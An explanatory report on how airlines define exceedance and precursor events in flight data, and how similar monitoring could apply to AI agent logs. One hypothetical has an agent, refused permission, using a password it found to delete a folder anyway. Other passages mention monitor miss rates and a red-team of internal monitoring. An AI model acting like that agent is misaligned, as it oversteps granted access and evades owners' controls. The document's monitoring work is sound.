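# Defining exceedance events and precursor indicators in AI deployment data

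## What are exceedances and precursors?

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine, non-punitive analysis of data recorded on ordinary flights to find hazards before they cause an accident. Airlines search the data for exceedances, which are recorded values that pass a preset limit, such as a landing force above a certain level. They do this because some exceedances are also precursors, meaning events or conditions that make a particular serious failure more likely and that people can see before it happens. AI systems also leave records of their conversations and actions, and the companies that run them could search those records in a similar way, though it is not yet clear how well that would work. Aviation is a sensible place to start because FDM is more than half a century old and European law requires it.

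### One hard landing

On 18 July 2008, an Airbus A321 carrying 219 passengers flew from Ibiza to Manchester. The commander let a co-pilot who was on his first day of line training, which is supervised flying on ordinary passenger services, land the aircraft. Just before touchdown, a pilot has to raise the nose to slow the descent, which is called the flare. The co-pilot did not flare enough, and the aircraft came down firmly and, by the commander's account, bounced. It then taxied to its stand and everyone got off unhurt. *Airbus A321-211, G-DHJH* (2009), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes the flight.

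Sensors recorded a peak vertical acceleration of 2.66g during the landing (a parked aircraft registers 1g, the ordinary pull of gravity) and a descent rate of about 14 feet per second at touchdown. A computer on board compares such values with fixed limits and writes a structural report when a landing meets any of five conditions. Two of these are a vertical acceleration above 2.6g within half a second of touchdown and a descent faster than 9 feet per second. This landing met both, so the computer wrote a report. The landing was now an event, meaning one detection of conditions that engineers had defined in advance.

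Nobody read the report at the time. Both pilots thought the landing had not been heavy. The commander asked some of the airline's engineers, who had been passengers on the flight, and they told him that nobody needed to do anything if the flight-deck printer had produced no report and he did not think the landing was heavy. The printer had produced nothing because nobody had set up that aircraft's computer to print automatically. The aircraft made two more flights. Engineers searched the computer and found the report only after a 22 July inspection, which regulators had ordered for an unrelated reason, found a crack right through one of the lugs that support the left main landing gear. The descent rate put the landing in the "severe hard" class, for which the airline should have made in-depth inspections before the next flight. The airline made those inspections late and found no damage directly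 attributable to the landing.

An airline has reason to care about a landing that, as far as those inspections could tell, broke nothing. Nobody could have known that on the evening of 18 July, because a force beyond the structural limit can leave damage that no one sees from the cockpit. This is why the manual calls for an inspection instead of relying on the pilots' impression. Stress on landing gear also adds up from one flight to the next. EOFDM's *Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors* (2022), written by a voluntary forum of European airlines, regulators, software vendors and researchers, recommends evaluating the stresses of all an aircraft's previous flights together, and cites a 2015 accident at Khajuraho in India to which accumulated stress may have contributed. A hard landing is also evidence about how people fly and how an airline trains them, and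 the same mistake by another crew, on a shorter runway or in worse weather, could have a worse outcome.

The airline afterwards switched on automatic printing across its Airbus fleet. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), wrote to every airline it licenses about the need to train crews to report suspected hard or heavy landings (*Reporting of Suspected Hard/Heavy Landings*, 2009).

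### What the words mean

An exceedance is one kind of event. EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021) defines an event as a single detection, by software, of conditions that someone set beforehand. Those conditions need not involve exceeding a numerical limit. For example, EOFDM recommends raising an event whenever a pilot moves the flap lever in the minute before take-off. Regulators use "exceedance" a little more loosely. CAA's guidance to airlines, *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, applies the word to deviations from flight manual limits, standard operating procedures, or good airmanship. The limits and procedures are written down, but good airmanship is a matter of judgement until someone turns it into a rule that software can apply.

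Accident, incident and near miss, by contrast, are terms that classify events by the harm done or narrowly avoided. Walker's *Redefining the Incidents to Learn From* gives the British definition of an aircraft accident as an event in which someone suffers fatal or serious injury in connection with the aircraft, or the aircraft sustains damage or structural failure. An incident is less serious, and an "occurrence" is less serious still. Near miss is a looser, everyday term for a case in which luck or a late correction narrowly prevented harm.

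An exceedance is a measured value that passes a set limit, whether or not any harm results. AAIB classified the Manchester landing as an accident, listing the cracked lug as damage and no injuries, so that landing was both an exceedance and an accident. Most exceedances are neither accidents nor incidents. According to Walker, an airline with more than 200 aircraft detects around 7,000 "red" events a month, the grade that calls for immediate investigation, and passengers would not notice most of them.

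It is harder to show that an event is a precursor than that it is an exceedance. Anyone with the recording of a flight can check whether its landing exceeded 2.6g. Calling such landings precursors means claiming that, across many flights, a particular failure follows them more often than it follows other landings. The failure has to be named, because the same event can be a warning or an outcome depending on which failure is being studied. For example, EOFDM puts the structural limit for hard landings in the A320 fleet at 2.6g and recommends setting the alarm lower. A landing between the alarm and the limit calls for no repair, but a growing number of them may mean that truly hard landings are on the way. The hard landing is the failure to prevent here, but an engineer worried about landing gear collapse would treat it as a warning.

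The Manchester landing was an exceedance, by a small margin in acceleration and a large one in descent rate, but the bulletin gives little evidence that it was a precursor to failure. Inspectors found no damage they could attribute to it. The co-pilot made two good landings the next day and went on to finish his training to a good standard. The bulletin reports no later failure resulting from the touchdown. One landing cannot show that exceedances of 2.6g have no predictive value in general, and requiring an inspection was still right.

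Some exceedances come from noise or faulty data and cannot warn of anything, and even a genuine one is only as reliable as its measurement. The computer's report on the Manchester landing gave a descent rate of 11.5 feet per second, and its figures put the landing in the "hard" class. Later analysis of flight data gave 14 feet per second, which made the landing "severe hard". The AAIB calls the second figure approximate because the recorder sampled height only once a second, so the more severe classification and the extra inspections that came with it depended on an estimate.

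The opposite case, a warning without an exceedance, is more worrying. The Manchester landing had a plausible precursor. The co-pilot's earlier training report noted that he had flared slightly late on two occasions, and he had flared late at Ibiza on the outbound flight that same day. An instructor could see this, yet nothing in the account suggests that any recorded value had passed a limit before Manchester.

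AAIB's *Airbus A321-231, G-MARA, 28 July 2008* (2014) summarises a starker example from ten days later, when another A321 landed hard and flat. Following the maintenance manual, an engineer compared the recorded values with the manual's thresholds, found that none had exceeded them, and concluded that no inspection was necessary. On the next flight the crew could not retract the landing gear. The landing had damaged the nose gear internally, but the thresholds did not detect this kind of landing.

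Leading and lagging indicators are based on counts over many flights. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, such as the share of landings above an alarm level. A lagging indicator counts harm already done, such as the number of fatal accidents. In Walker's medical comparison, high cholesterol is a leading indicator of poor coronary health, and a heart attack is a lagging one. He cautions that a leading indicator must have a real association with the outcome, and that in many cases nobody has formally tested for one.

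Walker's figures show that the two kinds of indicator can move differently. From 2000 to 2009, UK passenger flights on aircraft above 5.7 tonnes had no fatalities, the lagging indicator, while reported occurrences rose by 20 per cent. Walker suggests that this combination can mean an industry has been lucky. It could also mean that crews became more willing to report, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

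### From explaining crashes to watching ordinary flights

The first flight recorders were built to help investigators explain crashes. When de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in 1953 and 1954, investigators had little data. In Australia, David Warren built a prototype that stored four hours of cockpit speech and control signals on a loop of steel wire, inside a case strong enough to survive a crash. The UK made flight data recorders mandatory in 1965.

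A second use had begun a year earlier, in 1964, when, as Walker recounts, a British programme started fitting extra recorders to a small sample of aircraft to learn what ordinary landings and turbulence looked like. The programme ran for about forty years. During the 1970s the two uses split between two devices: the crash-survivable recorder that the public calls a black box, and the quick access recorder, whose data airline staff can easily retrieve in routine service. A Boeing 707 of 1958 recorded five quantities on metal foil, while some quick access recorders now store more than 2,000.

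The industry moved in this direction because flying became safer. Walker observes that most airliners spend 30 or 40 years in service without anyone needing the black box for its original purpose, so an industry that learned only from crashes would now have very little to learn from. The Manchester investigation relied on the newer practice. By the time anyone told the AAIB about the landing, the two later flights had overwritten the cockpit voice recording, and the investigators used data the airline had already collected for its own monitoring programme.

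EU law requires airlines to run a flight data monitoring programme for every commercial aeroplane with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg, and helicopter operators must do the same for certain offshore flights, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025). The UK has kept the aeroplane rule since leaving the EU. The Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* requires the programme to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data. These protections are needed because an airline relies on pilots to explain what the sensors recorded, and pilots who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet.

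The law does not include a list of limits for airlines, and until recently the official guidance set no minimum range of risks for them to monitor. From 1 January 2028, EASA's *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) adds a minimum set of risks to the guidance, along with minimum standards for collecting and analysing the data. The new material is formally non-binding.

### The same idea applied to AI

The AI counterpart of a flight is a session, which is one conversation with an AI system or one run of an AI agent. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps instead of giving a single answer. It acts through tool calls, which are actions it takes through other software, such as running a command or sending a message. Deployment data are the records of this activity, including conversations, actions, permissions and user reports. A monitor is software, often a language model,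 that scores sessions for a defined kind of event, much as the computer on the A321 compared each landing with its five conditions.

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear out old files. The agent tries to delete a folder, receives an error because it lacks permission, finds a password in another file, and uses it to delete the folder anyway. The folder turns out to be junk, so nothing is lost and the task is complete. The tool calls are logged on a server, but nobody reads the log. This hypothetical case broadly resembles the Manchester landing.

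A session is an exceedance only if it broke a limit that somebody had already written down, for instance that an agent must never use a password nobody gave it. Whether it is a precursor depends on whether sessions like it precede serious failures more often than other sessions do, which nobody can tell from one log. As with the second A321, an agent might also do real damage through a series of steps that the rules individually allow. Flight data records acceleration as a number, but much of what matters in an agent's session is text, which a person or a monitor has to interpret before anyone can count it.

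How much AI companies can learn from airlines therefore depends on which events in the use of AI systems could warn of serious failures, and on how far people can name those events in advance rather than search the records for patterns nobody has thought to name. Airlines have never relied on named events alone. CAA guidance calls for them to keep measurements from all flights, including uneventful ones, so that analysts can spot a trend before any value reaches its limit. EOFDM also wants analysts to be free to investigate a suspected new threat that isn't on the airline's official list of risks. But named events came first in aviation and still account for most daily monitoring. They are based on decades of accidents and on structural limits that engineers can calculate, and nobody has yet worked out an equivalent of the 2.6g limit for AI agents.

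## How does aviation turn a known danger into a measured event?

Engineers can calculate how hard an A320 may land before it needs inspection, which gives airlines a limit to check each landing against. Most dangers have no such limit, including the known danger of running off a runway. A flight recorder stores heights, speeds and lever positions, and no single value shows that an aircraft is about to leave the runway. Someone has to work out which recorded values would look unusual on a flight heading for that accident, then write a rule that software can apply to every flight. EOFDM, the European flight data forum, publishes a method for doing this, with more than eighty numbered entries.

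### From an accident to a list of warnings

The method works backwards from the accident. EOFDM chose four types of accident: runway excursion (the aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway), loss of control in flight, mid-air collision, and controlled flight into terrain (the crew flies into the ground, water or an obstacle while still in control of the aircraft).

For each type, one working group looks for precursors and another writes the rules. EOFDM's *Review of Controlled Flight Into Terrain (CFIT) Precursors From an FDM Perspective* describes the first group's method. Its members read existing analyses, including a 2015 accident report by the airline association IATA and an article that also drew on pilots' reports, simulator training and audits. They listed the precursors they found there and kept those that flight data could best capture: poor visibility, altimeter errors,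 departures from the intended path, alerts from the terrain warning system, and loss of separation from terrain.

Poor visibility is also on that list. It contributed to various terrain accidents, but the group found it very hard to assess from recorded data, so an airline also has to use weather reports. A list made this way reflects what recorders store as well as what causes accidents.

For runway excursions, the list has 34 entries, from engine power changes during take-off (RE01) to erroneous guidance (RE34). Some clearly come from real flights. On 21 July 2017, a Boeing 737-800 accelerated too slowly on take-off because its flight management computer held the wrong outside temperature and had calculated the wrong thrust. Entry RE14 cites this case and defines an event as too large a difference between the temperature in the computer and the temperature measured by the aircraft's sensors.

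### The four parts of a definition

Each definition must specify when the software should look (the search window), what value it extracts (the measurement), which deviation it looks for (the event), and how large that deviation must be (the threshold).

Entry RE28, "Long flare", covers aircraft that float for too long while the pilot raises the nose before touchdown, which leaves less runway to stop on. The aim is to detect where the flare starts and estimate how far the aircraft then travels before touching down. However, some pilots flare sharply and others so smoothly that EOFDM had no reliable way to find the starting point. Its intermediate solution is to measure the time from 50 feet above the aerodrome to touchdown. The software searches the landing phase and needs only one parameter, radio altitude, which is the height above the ground. It raises a "Long flare" event if the time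 exceeds a threshold that each airline chooses. The entry recommends further work on finding the real start of the flare.

So the event called "Long flare" doesn't strictly measure the flare. It measures time spent below 50 feet, which is easier to extract and should usually rise when the flare is long. Other runway-excursion entries take the same form:

| Event | Search window | Measurement | Raise an event if |
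|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal input temperature | Take-off | Temperature in the flight computer minus measured outside temperature | The difference exceeds the threshold |
| Short distance after lift-off | Take-off | Distance from the lift-off point to the end of the runway | The distance is below the threshold |
| Bounced landing | Landing | Number of times the main landing gear goes from air to ground | The number is more than one |
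| Hard landing | Landing, near touchdown | Highest vertical acceleration | The value exceeds the threshold |

Analysts often have to measure a stand-in for the quantity they care about. For an overrun, EOFDM would ideally monitor how much runway remains once the aircraft has stopped. But the touchdown point is hard to locate from ordinary recordings, and runways differ in length, so entry RE32 uses energy at touchdown instead. An aircraft that touches down at speed v and slows at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops, so its stopping distance grows with the square of touchdown speed, as kinetic energy does. The software divides the square of the actual ground speed by the square of a reference speed, set 5 knots below the target approach speed. An aircraft that touches down 10 per cent faster than the reference has a ratio of 1.21 and, with equal braking, needs 21 per cent more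 runway. The ratio leaves out runway length, so a high value may be harmless on a long runway.

### Where thresholds come from

EOFDM gives three sources for a threshold. The firmest is a physical or maintenance limit that the manufacturer publishes, such as the structural limit for hard landings or the maximum speed with the flaps extended.

The second source is the airline's operating procedures, which set limits such as the maximum taxi speed, or the speeds and descent rates that make an approach "stable". Exceeding the taxi limit by one knot damages nothing, so the airline has to decide whether very small exceedances matter. EOFDM lets it set the lowest threshold at the procedure's value or slightly above or below it. For more severe grades, the airline can base thresholds on its own risk assessment or use a simple rule, such as 10 and 20 per cent over. EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision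 2021/005/R* (2021) describes exceedance detection in terms of these two sources only.

When no manual or procedure gives a threshold, analysts can set one from the spread of past data. For example, there is no absolute reference for how quickly an airliner should roll in flight, but an unusually fast roll may mean that it flew through another aircraft's wake. Analysts plot the highest roll rate from each of many flights, see where ordinary values end, and might then choose the value that only 0.1 per cent of flights exceed. An airline with 200,000 flights a year would then get 200 events a year, and EOFDM advises considering what the airline will do with such events before choosing a percentage. It also points out that both ends of the distribution may be interesting.

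A threshold set from past data finds unusual flights, which may not be the dangerous ones. If most of an airline's crews land too fast, landing too fast will look normal. The airline also has to keep the threshold at the same value from year to year to see a trend. If it recalculated its 0.1 per cent threshold every year from that year's flights, it would find 0.1 per cent of flights every year, whether its flying had improved or got worse.

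The expected value can also vary from flight to flight. Aircraft manuals don't usually tabulate how quickly an aircraft should accelerate on take-off, because this depends on weight, temperature, air pressure, engine power and flap setting. Entry RE05 proposes fitting a linear regression to past take-offs, using it to predict the acceleration at 80 knots, and raising an event when the recorded value differs too much from the prediction. In five sample flights from one airline, the recorded and predicted values differed by less than 1 per cent. With this method, however, a faulty temperature sensor can distort the prediction and make a normal take-off look abnormal.

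None of these methods gives a threshold that suits every airline. UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* lists "High normal acceleration at landing" as an example event without a limit, and leaves airlines to set limits for their own aircraft and operations. EOFDM doesn't prescribe values either, and warns that one airline's thresholds may be wrong for another that flies differently.

### Why the hard-landing alarm sits below the limit

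If an airline set its threshold for hard-landing events at the A320's structural limit of 2.6g, its monitoring programme would find only the landings that maintenance engineers need to know about anyway. The airline would learn nothing from the landings that came close to the limit.

EOFDM therefore recommends a lower threshold. Suppose an airline records five landings at 1.3g, 1.9g, 2.2g, 2.4g and 2.7g. A threshold of 2.6g flags only the last, after the aircraft has taken a load that calls for inspection, while a threshold of 1.8g (an illustrative figure) flags four. If the number of landings between 1.8g and 2.6g then doubles over a season, the airline can look at its training, or at a particular runway, before more landings pass the structural limit. The airline has more events to review, but it can keep 2.6g as the threshold for the most severe grade and still send those landings to the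 engineers.

Changing only this threshold can turn a leading indicator into a lagging one, even though the sensor, search window and measurement stay the same. EOFDM gives the example of an aircraft with an assumed limit of 2.1g. Thresholds below 2.1g show how close landings come to the limit, so a count of these events can serve as a leading indicator. Thresholds above 2.1g show how far landings have exceeded the limit. By then the hard landing has already happened, so the count is a lagging indicator. The higher threshold has a practical advantage, because every event it produces calls for action under the maintenance instructions.

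Tail strikes, in which the rear of the aircraft touches the runway, get similar treatment. Manufacturers publish the nose-up angle at which the tail will hit with the landing gear fully compressed. EOFDM recommends setting the threshold some degrees below that angle, so that the event triggers before the tail would hit, and leaves each airline to study what margin suits its fleet.

### Choosing what to watch for one accident type

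No airline has to implement all 34 runway-excursion entries. EOFDM suggests starting with a small set of broad events that cover every phase of flight, then adding specialised ones. A broad event is close to the unsafe outcome. For instance, "Risk of runway overrun at landing" detects an aircraft going too fast for the remaining runway, whatever the reason. It is therefore likely to catch most of the dangerous landings, but an analyst must still work out which aircraft touched down too far along the runway and which braked too late or too little.

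A specialised event detects one particular deviation. A long take-off may result from weak acceleration or from raising the nose too late or too slowly. Weak acceleration may in turn come from a wrong thrust setting or from brakes left on. With an event for each of these, the airline can see what to fix. Specialised events may also flag many flights that were in no danger, such as one that landed fast on a very long runway. A programme with only specialised events will miss problems nobody anticipated, so the broad events are worth keeping alongside them.

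The CAA made this selection for landing excursions in a project it published in December 2012. *Exploiting Runway Excursion Precursors* (Darby, 2013) describes how the regulator worked with the software supplier Aerobytes and an unnamed airline. The airline complained that monitoring hundreds of events was time-consuming and could produce varied analysis. The partners wanted a few measures that any airline could add to its existing software, so they avoided parameters that many aircraft do not record.

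The project used data from several A320s, covering 587 flights in summer and 250 in one winter month. The software found the touchdown and worked backwards to the point where the landing gear and flaps were still up, which marked the start of the approach. The landing phase ran from touchdown until 90 seconds had passed, the aircraft had slowed below 50 knots, or its heading had changed by more than 20 degrees. The project examined twenty values from these two phases, including the height at which the crew lowered the gear, the airspeed at touchdown, and the time from touchdown to reverse thrust.

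The early results changed some of the definitions. Precision approaches, in which instruments guide the aircraft vertically as well as laterally, turned out to be so different from non-precision ones that the software first had to work out which kind each crew was flying. The project ended with these recommended limits:

- an approach that is still unstable below 1,000 feet when the crew is flying on instruments, or below 500 feet in visual conditions
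- a flare that covers more than 2,000 feet of ground before touchdown
- a touchdown more than 2,500 feet past the start of the runway
- an airspeed at the start of the runway above the calculated approach speed
- less than 4,000 feet of runway remaining at touchdown

A sample of 837 flights by one airline can show which values software measures reliably and how much ordinary landings vary, but it is far too small to show how often a landing outside these limits ends in an excursion. Some limits are also crude, since they treat 4,000 feet of icy runway the same as 4,000 feet of dry runway.

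Whether a landing exceeds the flare limit can depend on what is measured. The CAA measured distance, whereas EOFDM's entry uses time. At 135 knots over the ground, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in about nine seconds. With a 20-knot headwind it would need more than ten, so a nine-second rule would flag a landing that the distance rule allows. Two airlines could both report a rate of "long flares" but count different landings, which becomes a problem when they share figures.

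### Making the rule work on real flights

Even a sensible rule can fail on real recordings, because sensors produce spikes and a single false reading may cross a threshold. One remedy is a confirmation time, so that the software raises an event only if the condition lasts for a set period. For example, it ignores a reading that exceeds the taxi speed limit for an instant but records an event if the speed stays above the limit for several seconds. Another remedy is to require two signs at once, such as both the sound and the light of a terrain warning. Neither remedy suits every event. The peak force of a touchdown is so brief that a confirmation time of several seconds would remove every hard landing along with the false readings.

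EOFDM gives an example of a testing plan with three stages. Analysts first run the rule on flights where they know the event happened, usually from crew reports, and check that it detects most of those events. They then run it on a week or a month of ordinary flights to see how many false positives, or "nuisance events", it produces. Finally, they widen the sample and add aircraft models. A control set of harmless flights with manoeuvres that might falsely trigger the rule also helps. If the event is very rare, analysts can temporarily lower the threshold, confirm that the logic works on more common cases, and then restore the original threshold.

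A small mismatch between a rule and the available data, or between its formula and its purpose, can badly distort the results. One helicopter rule measured how quickly the nose pitched at take-off while groundspeed was 15 knots or less. When an operator used it on an aircraft that did not record groundspeed, many flights came back with a pitch rate of zero. The fix was to use airspeed and extend the window to 40 knots. EOFDM's own slow-acceleration rule could also be coded wrongly. As printed, it subtracts the predicted acceleration from the actual one and raises an event if the result is above a threshold. The explanation beside it refers to any significant difference, so the intention is clear enough, but software that followed the formula literally would flag aircraft that accelerate much faster than predicted.

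Errors continue after testing because sensors still fail once a rule is in daily use. Analysts therefore check the data around each event and mark the event valid or invalid before it enters the statistics. EOFDM calls for this check on every high-severity event. False positives are fairly easy to find because each one appears among the events that analysts see. A very high event rate can also be a sign of false positives, and may mean that the threshold needs to change.

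False negatives are harder to find because a missed event raises no alarm, and no airline can manually review every flight without one. EOFDM suggests comparing the monitoring programme's results with reports from outside the system. European law obliges airlines to report certain occurrences, so analysts can check whether the programme also detected them. If it did not, the rule, the threshold or the data needs attention.

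This check only covers misses that somebody noticed. Crews sometimes don't realise that anything happened, as at Manchester, where both pilots thought the landing had been normal enough. If the software also misses the event, there will be no report to check it against. The check can show that a rule misses some events, but a clean result doesn't prove that the rule catches them all.

### Severity is not risk

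Airlines grade valid events so that analysts know which to examine first. EOFDM offers an example scale with four levels. For an aircraft descending towards the ground, level 0 is a brief and limited excess over the recommended descent rate. Level 1 is a "sink rate" alert from the terrain warning system, level 2 is a "pull up" alert, and level 3 is a "pull up" alert on a flight that also came within a set distance of the ground. Level 0 events are useful mainly for tracking trends, whereas a level 3 event would normally lead to a full investigation.

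Software can assign these levels because they follow a fixed rule, and for the same reason they don't measure risk. Two aircraft may cross the start of the runway at the same excessive speed and receive the same grade, though one has a long, dry runway and the other a short, wet one. Judging the risk means looking at the weather, the traffic, the crew's account and anything else that bears on how badly the flight could have ended. EOFDM holds that nobody can fully automate this step. Some serious dangers, such as a laser attack on a crew or a near collision with a vehicle on the ground, never receive a grade because they leave no clear trace in flight data.

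Turning grades into scores can easily obscure this distinction. EOFDM shows how an airline might weight events by level and add them up, giving a single total for a month with 30 events at level 0, 15 at level 1 and 2 at level 2. The two level 2 events make up a quarter of that total with weights of 1, 2 and 10, but almost half with weights of 1, 5 and 50. Because the choice of weights changes the result even when the flights are the same, EOFDM requires a rationale for it.

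### What European guidance will expect from 2028

All of this is voluntary good practice. The official guidance has lacked minimum standards, and EASA lists other faults: outdated examples, little advice on how monitoring should feed into an airline's wider safety management, and data protection that needs to be clearer when airlines combine flight data with other records or use the data for purposes other than safety.

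After a serious incident involving an Airbus A340 at Bogotá's airport in March 2017, the French accident investigation bureau recommended that EASA ensure European airlines monitor take-off performance, including at least long take-offs. UK investigators made a similar recommendation to their own regulator after a serious incident involving a Boeing 737-800 at Kuusamo, Finland, in December 2021, and pointed airlines to EOFDM's precursors.

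The new guidance sets conditions for each stage, including how many flights an airline should collect data from and how soon it should notice that an aircraft has stopped supplying it. The minimum set of risks includes those relevant to all aeroplane operators, such as those EASA identifies in its annual safety review, and signs that an aircraft may no longer be airworthy. Under EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025), an offshore helicopter operator's core set of events or measurements should cover its most significant risks as far as possible. Airlines should also document their algorithms and the types of occurrence they monitor.

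EASA also adds two terms to the guidance, "significant FDM event" and "FDM event validation". They seem to formalise earlier recommendations from the CAA project, which called its shortlisted events "significant" and told airlines to validate every one.

EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R*, dated 2 December 2025, keeps the older guidance in force until the end of 2027. EASA allowed two years because airlines will have to change their procedures and software, and some may need to renegotiate agreements with pilots' representatives.

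## What does AI deployment data record, and how does text become a count?

An event rule can only use what the recorder stores, so an airline that wants to monitor poor visibility has to add weather reports to its flight data. Event rules for AI have the same limit. Companies can log nearly everything that passes between a user, a model and its tools, but different companies hold different parts of the log, and much AI use leaves no record that anyone could search.

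Both developers and deployers can keep these records. A developer trains the model and often runs it for others, while a deployer builds a product on the model or uses it in its own work. Anthropic is both when it runs its own model in Claude Code, its coding agent.

### What a company can record

| Record | What it can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | What the user asked and how the model answered | What the user did with the answer |
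| Tool calls and results | Which commands the agent ran and what came back | Whether the action was real or part of a test |
| Permission requests | Which actions the agent asked to take and whether the user agreed | Whether the user read the request |
| Interruptions | When a person stopped the agent | Why, unless the person explains |
| Refusals | Which requests the model declined | Whether the user got the same help elsewhere |
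| User reports | Problems that somebody noticed and described | Problems that nobody noticed |
| System version | Which model, instructions and tools were in place | Changes to outside software that the agent used |

How much of this a company sees depends on whether it runs the product or only supplies the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from both situations. In Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. Other companies' software reaches its models through an interface called the API, where Anthropic sees requests from thousands of customers but has no reliable way to link them into sessions. It therefore studied API traffic one tool call at a time and could not reconstruct how single actions add up to longer sequences. An agent that does damage through a series of individually permitted steps would be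 hard to find in such data.

Deployers also have trouble combining their records. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects problems that experts raised at three workshops in 2025 and in 87 papers. One problem is that the parts of an AI system often run on many machines, each with its own log. When several agents work together, communication delays make it impossible to capture what all of them were doing at one instant. The report doesn't measure how common each problem is.

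### What never reaches the record

An airline knows how many flights it flew, so it can calculate what share supplied no data. AI companies often can't do this. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, and the developer can't see or count those sessions. Such models are also impossible to retract, as one workshop participant told Rao and colleagues. Employers have a smaller version of this problem when staff use AI through personal accounts, even though the company provides an approved tool.

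Privacy creates other gaps. If a developer has promised not to retain a customer's data, nobody can search it later for a newly defined event. Logs that do exist may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, so outside researchers may never see them. These gaps probably aren't random, since customers with sensitive work have the most reason to ask for privacy. A low event rate among customers whose data is available is therefore weak evidence of a low rate among the rest.

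Developers' own use of their models is another gap in the data, at least for outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which doesn't show whether a developer's monitors cover the agent activity that matters inside the company. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, but a test this small can't establish what share of internal activity escaped monitoring. During a later review at OpenAI, the evaluators could not directly access relevant infrastructure data and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

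Finally, a session log records only what happens within the session. Anthropic can see that a model ordered a financial trade through the API but cannot tell whether the trade went through. Some harms may not be visible in any single session, such as a slight bias in advice that could matter a great deal in total when thousands of people receive it.

User reports can fill some of these gaps, but unhappy users are more likely to answer a pop-up survey, and some users don't report problems because they don't know they can or find it too much trouble. The number of complaints therefore depends on how easy it is to complain.

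### From text to a label

An accelerometer measures a physical quantity, and engineers can find its error by applying a known force. Flight data can still be wrong, as the two descent rates for the Manchester landing showed. But the aircraft had one true rate of descent, which better instruments would have measured more accurately.

Most AI events have no such underlying quantity. Suppose a company wants to count sessions in which an agent used a password nobody gave it. The log contains the password and the command, but whether anyone gave the agent that password depends on the conversation. The user may have written "use whatever you need in the settings folder", and two careful readers could disagree about whether that covers a password the user had forgotten was there.

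To turn such text into a count, the company first writes a definition and decides how to classify awkward cases like this one. A monitor then applies the definition to every session. People label a sample of the same sessions without seeing the monitor's labels, and comparing the two sets gives the monitor's recall (the share of true cases it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless sessions it flags). The company needs both rates to correct the count, which it then divides by the amount of use.

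Software can log some events without a person or model reading the text, such as a failed command, a user pressing stop, or a session lasting forty minutes. Researchers can also use these logs to check a monitor. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model labelled about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by the kind of work in them. In more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, automatic records confirmed that code had changed. This supports those labels, but it doesn't show how many sessions with code changes the model labelled as something else.

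Other labels in the same study were harder to check. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code, so it counted a "verified success" when the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. People in management occupations scored slightly higher than software engineers. Managers may be better at directing an agent, but Anthropic points out that they may also be more likely to say when they get what they asked for, in which case the label partly measures how people write.

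Anthropic cautions that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth, meaning the correct answers used to test a monitor. NIST's report lists missing ground truth as a general barrier, because labels from real use are often late, expensive or unavailable. There may also be very few true cases to test on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

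### Correcting for an imperfect monitor

Suppose a monitor flags 300 of 100,000 sessions, or 0.30 per cent. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the monitor will have missed some true cases, so the true rate is probably different. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction uses recall and specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The flagged sessions are a mixture of true cases that the monitor caught and harmless sessions that it flagged by mistake:

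flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)**

With a recall of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.8 per cent, the true rate is (0.003 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.998 − 1), which is 0.001 / 0.898, or about 0.11 per cent. Of the 300 flagged sessions, about 100 are true cases and 200 are false alarms. The monitor missed about 11 other true cases.

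If the specificity were 99.7 per cent, the top of the fraction would be zero, and so would the estimated true rate. A monitor that wrongly flags 3 in every 1,000 harmless sessions would produce about 300 flags even if the event never happened. At 99.9 per cent, the estimate would be 0.22 per cent. Recall matters much less here. If it were 70 per cent instead of 90, with specificity at 99.8 per cent, the estimate would rise only from 0.11 to 0.14 per cent.

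Counting rare events therefore requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 sessions and confirm that all are harmless, and the monitor flags 20 of them. Its estimated specificity is 99.8 per cent, but with so few false alarms, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their number runs from about 12 to 31. Even with this much review, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 0.20 per cent.

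The formula also assumes that the monitor performs on real traffic as it did in testing. A test set full of deliberately difficult cases would give the wrong recall and specificity for ordinary use. If the monitor misses more cases in Portuguese than in English, the estimated rate for Portuguese speakers will be too low unless the company measures the monitor's errors separately for each language. The formula can also produce a negative rate, even though a true rate cannot be negative. When it does, either the error rates are wrong for this traffic or chance has produced unusually few flags.

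A corrected total doesn't show which 100 of the 300 flagged sessions were flagged correctly, and that is what matters when somebody has to respond to each flag.

### Per session, user, tool call or hour?

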